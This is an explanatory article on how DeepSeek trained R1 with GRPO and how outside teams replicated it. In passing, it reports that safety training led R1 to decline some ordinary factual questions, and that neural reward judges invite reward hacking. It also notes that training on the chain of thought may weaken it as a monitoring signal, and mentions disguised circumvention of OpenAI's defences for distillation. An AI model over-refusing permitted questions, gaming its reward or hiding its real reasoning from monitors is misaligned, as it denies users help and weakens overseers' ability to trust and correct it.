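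Clipping keeps one batch of answers from changing the model too much. Take ε to be 0.2, a common choice. Once a correct answer has become 1.2 times as likely as before, raising its probability further doesn't increase the formula's value. Neither does pushing a wrong answer below 0.8 times its old probability. The "min" matters when training has moved in the wrong direction. If a wrong answer has become 1.5 times as likely, the clipped term is 1.2 × −0.58 = −0.69 and the unclipped term is −0.87. The formula takes the lower value, so training still pushes the answer's probability back down.

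The drift term Dᵢ is 0 when the new model and the reference model assign an answer the same probability, and positive otherwise. If the reference model assigns an answer twice the probability that the new model does, Dᵢ is 2 − log 2 − 1, or about 0.31.

GRPO does without PPO's second network. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) explains that this network is usually about as large as the model itself and is hard to train because the reward normally arrives only at the last token. The drawback is that GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a correct solution that starts badly and then recovers gets credit for both the bad start and the recovery. PPO's second network makes a new estimate after each token, so PPO can in principle give the bad start and the recovery different advantages.

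DeepSeek had first tried GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers to each question and used a neural network to score them. The model's score on MATH rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek removed both the SFT and the neural scoring, used a far larger base model and trained for thousands of updates.

### How well R1-Zero did

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 71.0%, according to the January paper. DeepSeek's later, peer-reviewed version gives the final figure as 77.9%. OpenAI had reported 74.4% for the o1 it announced in September. When R1-Zero answered each problem 64 times and DeepSeek took the most common answer, the January score rose to 86.7%, compared with 83.3% for o1.

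R1-Zero was much further behind in programming. It scored 50.0% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent coding problems, while o1 scored 63.4%. On Codeforces, a site for programming competitions, DeepSeek estimated R1-Zero's rating at 1,444, about 400 points lower than o1's.

R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although no reward depended on length. The model also began to go back over earlier steps and try other approaches. DeepSeek published one passage in which an intermediate version, partway through an equation, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again. The company attributed this behaviour to reinforcement learning alone. A single passage can't show whether reinforcement learning created the habit or made an existing one more common, since V3's base model had already been trained on a great deal of human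 problem-solving.

The curve of AIME scores was probably more valuable to outsiders than the anecdote. Unlike OpenAI with its curve for o1, DeepSeek also published the algorithm and the reward, and anyone could download the base model.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's output was unpleasant to read because it switched between languages mid-reasoning and did not set out answers clearly. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 separately, in four stages.

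DeepSeek called the first stage a cold start. It fine-tuned V3's base model on a few thousand long chains of thought, each ending with a summary. Some came from prompting models to write detailed answers and check them, and others were readable outputs from R1-Zero. Human annotators then cleaned them up.

The second stage repeated R1-Zero's reinforcement learning but added one reward, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language. DeepSeek found that this reward slightly lowered the model's performance but kept it because people preferred the result.

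For the third stage of R1's training, DeepSeek used the second-stage model to produce training examples. The model answered each problem several times, and DeepSeek kept only correct answers that were reasonably easy to read. Where no rule could check an answer, V3 compared it with the reference answer. This gave about 600,000 examples of reasoning, to which DeepSeek added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions, translation and other tasks. It then fine-tuned V3's base model on all 800,000 examples, instead of continuing to train the second-stage model.

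The fourth stage was another round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek still used fixed rules to score mathematics, code and logic, but for general requests it used neural reward models, which it had avoided for R1-Zero. It scored helpfulness on the final summary alone and harmlessness on the whole response, including the chain of thought.

OpenAI had said that it could not train o1's chain of thought in this way if it wanted to monitor it. Anyone can read R1's reasoning, but this training may make it a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. The safety training also lowered R1's score on a set of factual questions in Chinese, because it led R1 to decline to answer some of them. R1 scored 63.7%, below V3's 68.0%, and DeepSeek said that R1 could have scored over 70% without the safety training.

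The finished model, R1, was about as good as o1 at mathematics and competitive programming. The table compares R1 with the 17 December 2024 version of o1.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 71.0% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH, 500 problems | 90.2% | 95.9% | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2% | 50.0% | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
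| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 73.3% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6% | not given | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 24.9% | not given | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1's 0.6-percentage-point lead on AIME is meaningless, since it equals about a fifth of one problem on a 30-problem test. DeepSeek had difficulty using o1 from mainland China, so it took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, and the two companies may have tested their models under different conditions. o1 was clearly better at recalling facts and editing code. DeepSeek explained that it had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run.

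The later stages seem to have helped programming most. R1 scored almost 16 points higher than R1-Zero on LiveCodeBench but slightly lower on graduate-level science. DeepSeek did not publish scores after each stage, so outsiders could not tell which stage had caused the difference.

### The distilled models

R1 is the same size as V3 and, according to Epoch AI, has the same architecture. Even at 8 bits per parameter, its weights take up 671 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laboratory computer can hold. So DeepSeek also released six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It made them by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on the 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning.

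The results were very good for such a simple method. The smallest model solved 28.9% of the AIME problems, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. A 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen solved 72.6%, compared with 63.6% for OpenAI's o1-mini.

DeepSeek then ran reinforcement learning on the base version of the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen for more than 10,000 updates. This model reached only 47.0% on AIME, about the same as Alibaba's QwQ. DeepSeek concluded that small models gain more from imitating a strong model than from reinforcement learning, which would take enormous computing power and might still not match the results of imitation. This was one run on one base model, with settings that DeepSeek did not disclose, so a better run might have narrowed the gap. Still, the result suggested that many outsiders would get more immediate use from R1's weights than from its recipe.

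DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which, as Lambert noted in Interconnects, let companies and researchers train on the model's outputs. DeepSeek also sold those outputs cheaply, at $2.19 per million tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1.

### What DeepSeek said had failed

DeepSeek also described two approaches that had not worked, both of which outside teams had spent much of the autumn on. One was process reward models, and DeepSeek gave three reasons for dropping them. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is right, because automatic labels were not good enough and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, using a neural model to judge steps encourages reward hacking, just as using one to judge whole answers does. DeepSeek still found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search,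 but not useful enough to justify the extra computation in large-scale training.

The other failure was Monte Carlo tree search. DeepSeek had the model divide its solutions into marked steps, and a second network estimated which partial solutions were promising. DeepSeek trained both networks on the answers the search produced, then repeated the process. There were far more possible continuations than in chess, and when DeepSeek limited how many the search could explore from each point, it tended to settle on mediocre solutions. The search also depended on the second network's estimates, and that network was hard to train. Tree search could improve answers from a model DeepSeek had already trained, but DeepSeek could not get the model to keep improving by learning from its own searches.

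These reports of failure could have spared outsiders some duplicated work, and DeepSeek's researchers were well placed to judge process rewards because they had worked on them since 2023. But the account takes up less than two pages and gives no scores, model sizes or amounts of compute. DeepSeek warned that its failures did not prove the methods unworkable. A team halfway through a tree-search project in January 2025 had a good reason to reconsider, but it could not tell whether DeepSeek had made a mistake that the team might avoid.

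### What the January paper left out

DeepSeek withheld training data, including the cold-start examples and the 800,000 examples used for SFT. It also did not say how many problems it had used for reinforcement learning or where they came from. In the V3 report, DeepSeek said that it had increased the share of mathematics and code in the base model's training text, but not to what level, so the doubt about Qwen's training text also applies to R1-Zero.

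The company did not release its training code either. Lambert had hoped DeepSeek would describe its reinforcement learning systems as thoroughly as it had described those for V3. Reinforcement learning systems are awkward to build because they have to keep several models in memory and alternate between writing answers, checking them and updating the weights.

DeepSeek also left out most of R1's training settings. It had published the learning rate and batch size throughout training for V3's base model, but for R1 it gave neither, nor did it give the clip ratio or the size of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. It disclosed the number of answers generated per problem only later. Hugging Face observed that, without the code, nobody outside DeepSeek knew which settings worked best or how they should change with the type and size of model.

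*DeepSeekMath* gave some starting values, such as a learning rate of one millionth and a β of 0.04. But the experiment that used them limited answers to 1,024 tokens, which would have cut off most of R1-Zero's longer chains of thought. It also made only one update per batch of answers, so ρ was still 1 at each update and clipping had no effect. The experiment therefore could not help anyone choose a clip ratio for training with several updates per batch.

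Even the description of the reward was incomplete. DeepSeek wrote that it had added the accuracy and language rewards together, but, as Lambert pointed out, this means little without knowing the scale of each. The formula for GRPO was also ambiguous. *DeepSeekMath* gives a formula that works token by token and averages over the length of each answer, while the January paper gives one for whole answers without that average. A team writing its own code had to guess which version DeepSeek had used, and the choice affects how strongly training favours long answers over short ones.

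DeepSeek filled many of these gaps in September 2025, when it disclosed more of the settings, the amounts of data and the cost of training R1. It still did not publish the training data, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported.

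## January 2025 onwards: how much the closed laboratories had been withholding

The R1 paper described DeepSeek's training method, but OpenAI might have trained o1 quite differently. Only people inside the closed laboratories could compare the two methods. Several of them commented within days of R1's release, though all had commercial reasons to choose their words carefully.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic said about R1

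Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, came closest to confirming that the methods were alike. In late January, he posted his congratulations to DeepSeek and wrote that its researchers had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. He did not say which ideas, or how many others OpenAI had. His statement would be true even if OpenAI had graded o1's individual reasoning steps in addition to rewarding correct final answers, as DeepSeek did.

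Chen also argued that outsiders had overreacted, particularly about costs, and that OpenAI would keep adding computing power to both its base models and their reasoning. OpenAI benefited from presenting R1 as a repeat of work it had already done. The most credible word in the post is "independently", because it went against OpenAI's interests. That same week, the company was accusing DeepSeek of copying from its models.

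On 31 January, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered a question on Reddit about releasing model weights. He said he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, but that some colleagues disagreed and the matter was not the company's highest priority (reproduced in Willison, 2025). According to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025), he also favoured publishing OpenAI's research.

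Neither answer revealed anything about o1. Altman's remark about competition was more informative. Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI* quotes him as saying that OpenAI would produce better models but keep "less of a lead" than in previous years. Slashdot's *Sam Altman*, which reproduces a TechCrunch report, says that OpenAI was at the time courting Washington, pursuing a huge data-centre project and reportedly preparing one of the largest funding rounds in history. OpenAI lost nothing by talking about openness, but a company looking for investors had good reason not to volunteer that its lead was shrinking.

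In the longest response, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called V3 the real innovation and R1 much less interesting, since R1 "essentially replicates" OpenAI's o1. He explained that companies had only just begun to spend money on this kind of reinforcement learning, so spending $1 million instead of $100,000 could bring huge gains. For a while, he argued, several companies could therefore produce a good reasoning model from a strong base model. He guessed that making R1 from V3 had been very cheap. Scientific American reported that DeepSeek later put the cost at $294,000, which is within the range Amodei had mentioned.

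Amodei also included Anthropic among the companies that had found this training greatly improved performance in mathematics and coding competitions. Anthropic had not yet released a reasoning model, so at least one other closed laboratory had a result that university teams lacked and had not shared it with them. But Amodei had left OpenAI years before o1 and was judging its method from outside.

His essay suggests that the laboratories had many other secrets. He wrote that every leading company regularly finds ways to get the same performance from less computing power, but he did not say what they were. Most reduce the computing power needed by a factor of about 1.2, some by a factor of 2, and occasionally one by a factor of 10. Three of the small discoveries and one of the medium ones would together reduce it by a factor of about 3.5.

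Amodei used a similar calculation to argue that V3's low cost was normal. If the cost of a given level of performance falls fourfold each year, and V3 was about a factor of two behind the best American models of a year earlier, V3 should have cost an eighth as much as they did. Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" on training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If that means $30 million, V3 would be expected to cost just under $4 million. DeepSeek reported $5.6 million. Amodei concluded that DeepSeek was on the trend at best.

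If Amodei was right, the American laboratories already had methods about as efficient as those DeepSeek published. But the fourfold trend and the factor of two were his own estimates, and outsiders could not inspect Anthropic's methods. He also wrote that American companies would adopt any of DeepSeek's innovations they had not already discovered, so some may have been new to them. Amodei ran a competitor and was arguing for stricter controls on chip exports to China, an argument that is stronger if progress depends more on chips than on methods.

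### The 69-day and 130-day gaps

The public dates make OpenAI's lead look very short.

| Date | Event | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview | 0 |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek releases R1-Lite-Preview | 69 |
| 17 December 2024 | Date of the o1 version that DeepSeek compared with R1 | 96 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, and Moonshot AI releases Kimi k1.5 | 130 |

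The choice of dates makes a large difference. R1 came 130 days after o1-preview but only 34 days after the version of o1 that it matched. Both figures also measure the time between announcements, whereas OpenAI's real lead depends on when each company first got the method to work:

lead = gap between announcements + OpenAI's delay − DeepSeek's delay

OpenAI announced o1-preview about 130 days before DeepSeek announced R1, but its lead in getting the method to work also depends on how long each company then took to announce a model. If OpenAI had a working method nine months before it announced o1-preview, and DeepSeek had one a month before it announced R1, OpenAI's lead would have been about 130 + 270 − 30 = 370 days.

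Those delays are invented, but OpenAI's real delay was probably longer than DeepSeek's. Reports of its Q* project leaked ten months before o1-preview came out, although nobody outside the company knows how closely Q* resembled o1. DeepSeek seems to have published quickly. It released a preview in November, used an unfinished R1 to write training examples for V3, and released R1 within a month of V3.

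Amodei's essay offers a rare comparison between the gap in release dates and the gap in training dates, though for base models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024 and DeepSeek's V3 six months later, in December. Amodei put the gap between their training dates at seven to ten months.

In *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, a forum thread from November 2024, one commenter mocked people who think a rival has caught up because it matches something OpenAI has only just announced. Another tried R1-Lite-Preview and found it as good as o1-preview at school competition mathematics, but noticeably worse than an older OpenAI model in other respects. By the time R1 arrived, OpenAI had announced a stronger model, o3. Lambert thought o3 probably kept OpenAI technically ahead, although most people could not use it yet.

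Kimi k1.5 is better evidence than the dates that well-equipped companies could find the method by themselves. Its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, described training it by reinforcement learning without tree search, process reward models or a second network to estimate reward, all of which DeepSeek had also left out. Kimi k1.5 and R1 came out on the same day, as Lambert pointed out in Interconnects, so Moonshot cannot have learned its method from the R1 paper. R1-Lite-Preview had come out two months earlier, but DeepSeek published almost nothing about how it had trained that model.

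Moonshot and DeepSeek may still have shared sources. Both could read the same papers and had seen the same plots from OpenAI, and engineers at competing companies talk to one another and change jobs. Even so, at least two companies turned what they knew into a working model within four months of o1-preview's release.

### Whether DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's outputs

All this assumes that DeepSeek did not copy o1, though copying was possible. In November 2024, Huang and colleagues brought an ordinary Qwen model to about o1-preview's level on AIME by fine-tuning it on o1's long answers. If DeepSeek had done the same, R1 would show that a company can copy a model by collecting its answers, but it would be poor evidence that anyone could rediscover the training method.

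OpenAI made this accusation within days, telling the Financial Times that it had proof that DeepSeek had used distillation, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" but, as Fortune (2025) noted, gave no details. OpenAI also began raising the matter privately soon after R1 came out, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026).

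The magazine Entrepreneur contrasted OpenAI's claim with a post by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who wrote that DeepSeek "came up with new ideas and built them on top of other people's work". LeCun was praising open research, which Meta had an interest in promoting because it published the weights of its own models. He was not replying to OpenAI, which made its claim after his post.

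DeepSeek's researchers told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, Scientific American reported. Nature published a revised version of the R1 paper in September 2025. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* says that DeepSeek trained V3's base model only on web pages and e-books, but acknowledges that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model may therefore have picked up knowledge from those models indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not intentionally add such text in the final phase of the base model's training.

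How much this text could have helped depends on where it entered training. R1-Zero is the simplest case because it had no SFT, so reasoning from OpenAI's models could have reached it only through its base model, V3. DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model had seen a great deal of worked reasoning, and says this enabled it to produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to choose between. But most of the OpenAI text on the web in 2024 probably came from ordinary chat models, since o1 was new and hid its chain of thought. Such text could have taught V3 to set out a solution in steps, but would have contained few of the long, self-correcting chains that R1-Zero later wrote.

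R1 had more opportunities to copy OpenAI's models, because DeepSeek fine-tuned it twice on written examples. DeepSeek reportedly denied that OpenAI's models wrote the reasoning examples, but the denial did not cover the rest. If OpenAI's models wrote some of those, they could have influenced R1's style and knowledge, but they would not explain its mathematical ability.

DeepSeek also offered experimental evidence that a model can improve through reinforcement learning without having seen any of o1's output. It ran about 10,000 updates on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before anyone could have collected o1's answers. The resulting model solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems and 18.1% of the 2025 ones, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's own instruction-following version. The experiment does not rule out help from earlier OpenAI models, whose answers Alibaba's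 training text may have contained. DeepSeek also left out the base model's score, so the results do not show how much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The score of 22.3% was also far below R1's 79.8%.

DeepSeek's wording could mean that the experiment came before o1, or only that the release of Qwen2-Math-7B did. If the experiment did too, DeepSeek was using the method before OpenAI gave anyone a reason to look for it. At least some of the testing came after o1, because it included the 2025 AIME, which was held in February of that year.

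Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, told Nature's reporter that he could not be completely sure R1 had not been trained on OpenAI's examples. He thought other laboratories' replications showed that DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough without them. Huan Sun of Ohio State University, commenting on the published paper, called DeepSeek's rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Tunstall had some stake in the matter, because Hugging Face hosts R1 and had its own project to rebuild it, but other teams can repeat the kind of experiment he relied on. Nobody can check DeepSeek's denial without the company's data. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover of Nature?* introduces a commentary on the Nature paper that lists opaque disclosure of the training data among its main objections.

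American companies and officials made broader accusations in 2026. On 12 February, OpenAI sent a memo to the House select committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work. According to the Taipei Times, OpenAI said that it had detected new, disguised methods of getting past its defences and that DeepSeek was using American models' outputs to train R1's successor. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, described distillation as a way for Chinese companies to get round American controls on chips.

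In April, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told the same committee in written testimony that DeepSeek had created R1 through a "distillation attack". He cited DeepSeek's description of using external data, but external data does not have to come from OpenAI. He also said that Google, Anthropic and xAI had all accused Chinese companies of such attacks. ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems* reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, issued a memo that month about industrial-scale distillation by foreign companies, particularly Chinese ones.

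These accusations may well be right about later models, but they are weak evidence about R1, because a company that copied American models in 2025 might not have done so in 2024. American developers also stand to gain commercially from rules against distillation.

Proof that DeepSeek trained on answers from OpenAI's models would not show that it took its method from OpenAI, because those answers don't reveal the algorithm, the reward or the length of the training run. Chen could therefore credit DeepSeek with an independent discovery while OpenAI accused it of distillation. Copying would, however, cast doubt on whether the published method alone was enough to produce R1. Other teams can test that by running the recipe on their own base models.

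### What kind of secret OpenAI had

Some of the evidence suggests that OpenAI had withheld very little. The algorithm and the idea of rewarding correct answers had both been published before R1. *On DeepSeek's r1*, a commentary on the release, called the technique simple and said that both DeepSeek and OpenAI specialised in doing simple things well. According to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, R1 beat o1 on five of 11 tests in DeepSeek's own comparison. Lambert thought the release confirmed that new training recipes rarely protect a company for long, because a proof of concept or a leak usually spreads the knowledge.

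This is a fair description of how things looked to DeepSeek and Moonshot, but not to the university teams that had spent the autumn building search trees. Different methods can also produce equal scores, and Chen confirmed only that some of the ideas were the same.

OpenAI's main secret was more likely which of the simple approaches worked, and under what conditions. Researchers had already tried the approach DeepSeek used. Prithviraj Ammanabrolu, a computer scientist, reviewed his own experiments with automatically checked rewards, which he had begun in 2019 with the first GPT models. He concluded that DeepSeek had probably succeeded because base models had improved, while the reinforcement learning had stayed the same. Anyone who had tried the method a few years earlier would have had good reason to give it up.

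DeepSeek nearly had the same experience. The revised paper reports that its first attempts, on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. As the answers grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. A university team that tried the right method on a 7-billion-parameter model could easily have got the same poor result and concluded that it needed tree search after all. Knowing which method worked, and on what size of model, was worth most to teams that could not afford to run the experiments themselves. By keeping this secret, OpenAI gained at most a few months' protection from richer companies.

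Model size cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen2-Math-7B also has 7 billion parameters and did improve. Alibaba had built it for mathematics, so the training text probably made the difference. This supports a third possibility, that the laboratories' larger secrets concern data and engineering. Amodei's remarks about efficiency also support it, as does his condition that a company needs a strong base model before it can make a reasoning model cheaply. Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek*, a record of a meeting, attributes part of DeepSeek's speed to the kind of problem it chose. Participants thought the company would have had more trouble catching up if it had needed to start from scratch on long documents or on images and sound.

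DeepSeek published the algorithm but withheld the data, which may mean that it thought the data more valuable, though companies also withhold training text for fear of copyright claims. It shared much more about its engineering. As Stratechery points out, DeepSeek had already revealed many of the advances behind V3 when it released the previous model, V2. American laboratories could have read about them months before R1 made the company famous.

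The test scores fit the idea that OpenAI had better data, but don't prove it. OpenAI's o1 matched R1 in mathematics but was well ahead at recalling facts. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems does little to teach a model facts, so o1's better recall probably came from its base model. OpenAI may have had better training text or just trained a larger model. It has never disclosed o1's size, so outsiders cannot tell which.

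## January to June 2025: attempts to reproduce R1

Teams began trying to reproduce R1 within days of its release. Some used the weights to distil R1 into smaller models. Others used only the recipe and ran reinforcement learning on models that had not been trained on R1's answers. Both methods could produce a good reasoning model, but only reinforcement learning could test whether DeepSeek had described its training correctly, because distillation works however the original model was trained.

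### Training on R1's answers

DeepSeek did not release the 800,000 examples it had used to make its own distilled models, but outsiders could generate new examples because they had R1's weights. Most projects gathered problems with known answers, had R1 solve them, discarded the solutions that ended in a wrong answer, and fine-tuned a Qwen model on the rest. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the replications, collected the scores that each team reported. In a Qwen model's name, "Instruct" means that Alibaba had already trained the model to follow instructions.

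| Project | Examples or problems | Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own | 800,000 | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6% | not given |
| Light-R1 | about 79,000 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 73.0% | 64.3% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 68.0% | 49.3% |
| LIMO | 817 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 57.1% | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek's own | 800,000 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5% | not given |
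| Open-R1 | 220,000 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.3% | 23.3% |

Light-R1, from the Chinese company Qihoo 360, matched DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model with a tenth of the examples. The team had a small model attempt a million mathematics problems, kept about 76,000 that the model usually failed, and trained Light-R1 on R1's solutions to them. A second round of training used about 3,000 problems that were hard even for DeepSeek's distilled model.

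OpenThoughts covered code, science and puzzles as well as mathematics, and came close to DeepSeek's score. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenThoughts' larger model beat DeepSeek's on the 500 MATH problems. In the survey, DeepSeek's model scored higher, with 94.3% to OpenThoughts' 90.6%. Teams tested their models under different conditions, so differences of a few points in any of these comparisons may not be meaningful.

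Open-R1, Hugging Face's project to rebuild what DeepSeek had withheld, collected 220,000 mathematics problems with two to four R1 solutions each. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on this dataset scored almost 19 points below DeepSeek's model of the same size. Easy problems probably contributed to the gap, since Hugging Face got better results from a selection of 94,000 problems than from the whole set. DeepSeek's examples also covered more subjects. Nobody outside the company could tell which difference mattered, because DeepSeek had not released its examples.

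LIMO came from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where Qin and colleagues had built search trees the previous autumn. Its 817 examples brought a 32-billion-parameter model to 57.1%. The figure of 817 is a little misleading, because the team chose those problems from tens of millions, dropped the ones that an ordinary Qwen model could solve in a few attempts, and picked the clearest solutions from R1, other models and human experts. Even so, 817 solutions cannot teach a model much mathematics. They more likely showed the model how to apply what it already knew by reasoning at length and checking its work.

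Checking which solutions were correct was harder than it sounds. Bespoke Labs, which built a set of about 17,000 examples, kept 25% of R1's mathematics solutions when it checked them with fixed rules and 73% when it used GPT-4o-mini instead. GPT-4o-mini may have accepted some wrong answers, but rules that cannot recognise an answer in an unfamiliar format will reject many correct ones.

The AIME 2024 scores may also be too high. Of the projects in the survey, only Light-R1 and LIMO described properly removing test questions from their training data. The Light-R1 team found some of the 500 MATH test problems in several open datasets, including those of OpenThoughts and Open-R1. The 2025 AIME is a somewhat better check because it was new. OpenThoughts' larger model scored almost 19 points lower on it than on the 2024 exam, and Light-R1 scored 9 points lower, though the 2025 problems may have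 been harder for them.

### Reinforcement learning for $30 and $4,500

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the recipe on a small scale in *TinyZero*, whose citation is dated 24 January, four days after R1's release. They trained Qwen2.5 models to play Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 6 and 25 can make 94 as 4 × 25 − 6. A program can check any answer instantly, and the natural way to play is to try a combination, check it, and try another if it misses.

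The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, guessed an answer and stopped. Mindplex's *TinyZero emulates DeepSeek for $30 on a specific task* quotes Jiayi Pan, the Berkeley doctoral student who led the work, as saying that models from 1.5 billion parameters upwards learned to search, check themselves and revise. The training script needed only two graphics chips, and the code was free to download. The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* reported that the team claimed to have replicated R1 for under $30. But Pan told readers that the result held only for Countdown and not for general reasoning, as Mindplex also reported.

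TinyZero therefore cannot show that the recipe produces a model like R1, but it does show that a university group faced few obstacles to running a first experiment. The team used an existing training library and the Qwen2.5 models, which Alibaba had released in September 2024. Unless Pan and colleagues had begun before R1 came out, they needed no more than four days once they knew what to try.

DeepScaleR was more ambitious and used R1's weights as well as the recipe. Luo, Tan and colleagues took the smallest of DeepSeek's distilled models, with 1.5 billion parameters, and continued training it by reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition problems. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 28.8% to 43.1%, compared with 40.0% for o1-preview. That lead is about one problem, and o1-preview was a general-purpose model. The run took 3,800 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips and cost $4,500. The team released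 the model, data, code and training logs.

Luo and colleagues kept the cost down partly by setting a short limit on answers early in training. Generating answers takes up much of the computing time in this kind of training, and an untrained model wastes a lot of it on needlessly long ones. The team raised the limit to about 16,000 tokens after 1,040 updates and to 24,000 after 1,520. They estimated that copying DeepSeek's experiments directly, with answers of 32,000 tokens and about 8,000 updates, would take at least 70,000 chip-hours even for a model this small. At the price they paid, 70,000 chip-hours would cost about $83,000.

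The saving of almost 95% depended on both the gradual lengthening and the distilled starting model, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Ji and colleagues started from the same distilled model, trained it in stages of increasing difficulty, and reached 42.3%. The two teams used somewhat different methods, but their scores differed by only about a quarter of a problem, which suggests that the shared starting model accounts for much of both results.

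### The same recipe on ten base models

DeepSeek had demonstrated pure reinforcement learning on a model with 671 billion parameters, and nearly all the first replications used Qwen. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the recipe worked on other models. The team, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, TikTok and the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, ran GRPO on ten base models from four families. Each training set contained only about 8,000 school and competition problems, and the model wrote eight answers to each problem. Correct answers earned a reward of 1 and wrong answers earned 0. The team promised to release the code, models and analysis tools.

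All ten models improved on average across six sets of mathematics problems. On AIME, the hardest of the six, the results depended heavily on the base model. The scores below are averages over 32 attempts at each problem.

| Base model | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after | Six-test average before | Six-test average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2% | 0.2% | 10.6% | 22.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 5.3% | 18.6% |
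| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.0% | 0.6% | 11.3% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.3% | 15.6% | 40.3% | 55.2% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.5% | 13.1% | 27.6% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.5% | 27.2% | 45.9% | 61.9% |

DeepSeek had not explained several things that turned out to matter for weaker models, including the difficulty of the training problems. When Mistral-7B trained on hard problems, it rarely earned a reward, its answers grew longer without getting better, and training collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, gained least from the easiest problems. GRPO's formula predicts both failures, because the model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong or all right.

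The format reward that DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero also caused difficulties. When Zeng, Huang and colleagues penalised every answer that broke a formatting rule, Llama-3.1-8B spent its training learning the format and never learned to solve the problems. Even Qwen2.5-7B, which followed the rule from the start, got worse later in training.

They also tested SFT on short, clean solutions followed by reinforcement learning, the order most developers had used before R1. Mistral-Small-24B did better at first after SFT, but it reached a lower ceiling than the base model trained with reinforcement learning alone, and more SFT lowered that ceiling further. The fine-tuned models were also less likely to check their work or try alternatives. So a team that followed the standard practice of 2024 could have tried the right kind of reinforcement learning and still got a disappointing result. DeepSeek's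 report that R1-Zero had skipped SFT was useful, but outside researchers were the ones who showed that doing SFT first could limit later gains.

### Matching DeepSeek's result with the older algorithm

Outsiders could test the recipe most directly by repeating DeepSeek's own experiment on Qwen2.5-32B. The company had reported a score of 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 training updates, and anyone with enough chips could start from the same base model.

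Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached 48.1% in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. They worked at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company StepFun, which supplied the computing power. Their model also scored about half a point higher than DeepSeek's on the 500 MATH problems and on graduate-level science. They published the code, settings, training data and weights.

Their algorithm was PPO, the older method whose second network GRPO does without. Hu and colleagues used the simplest way of turning that network's estimates of the reward into an advantage:

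advantage of a token = final reward − estimated reward just before that token

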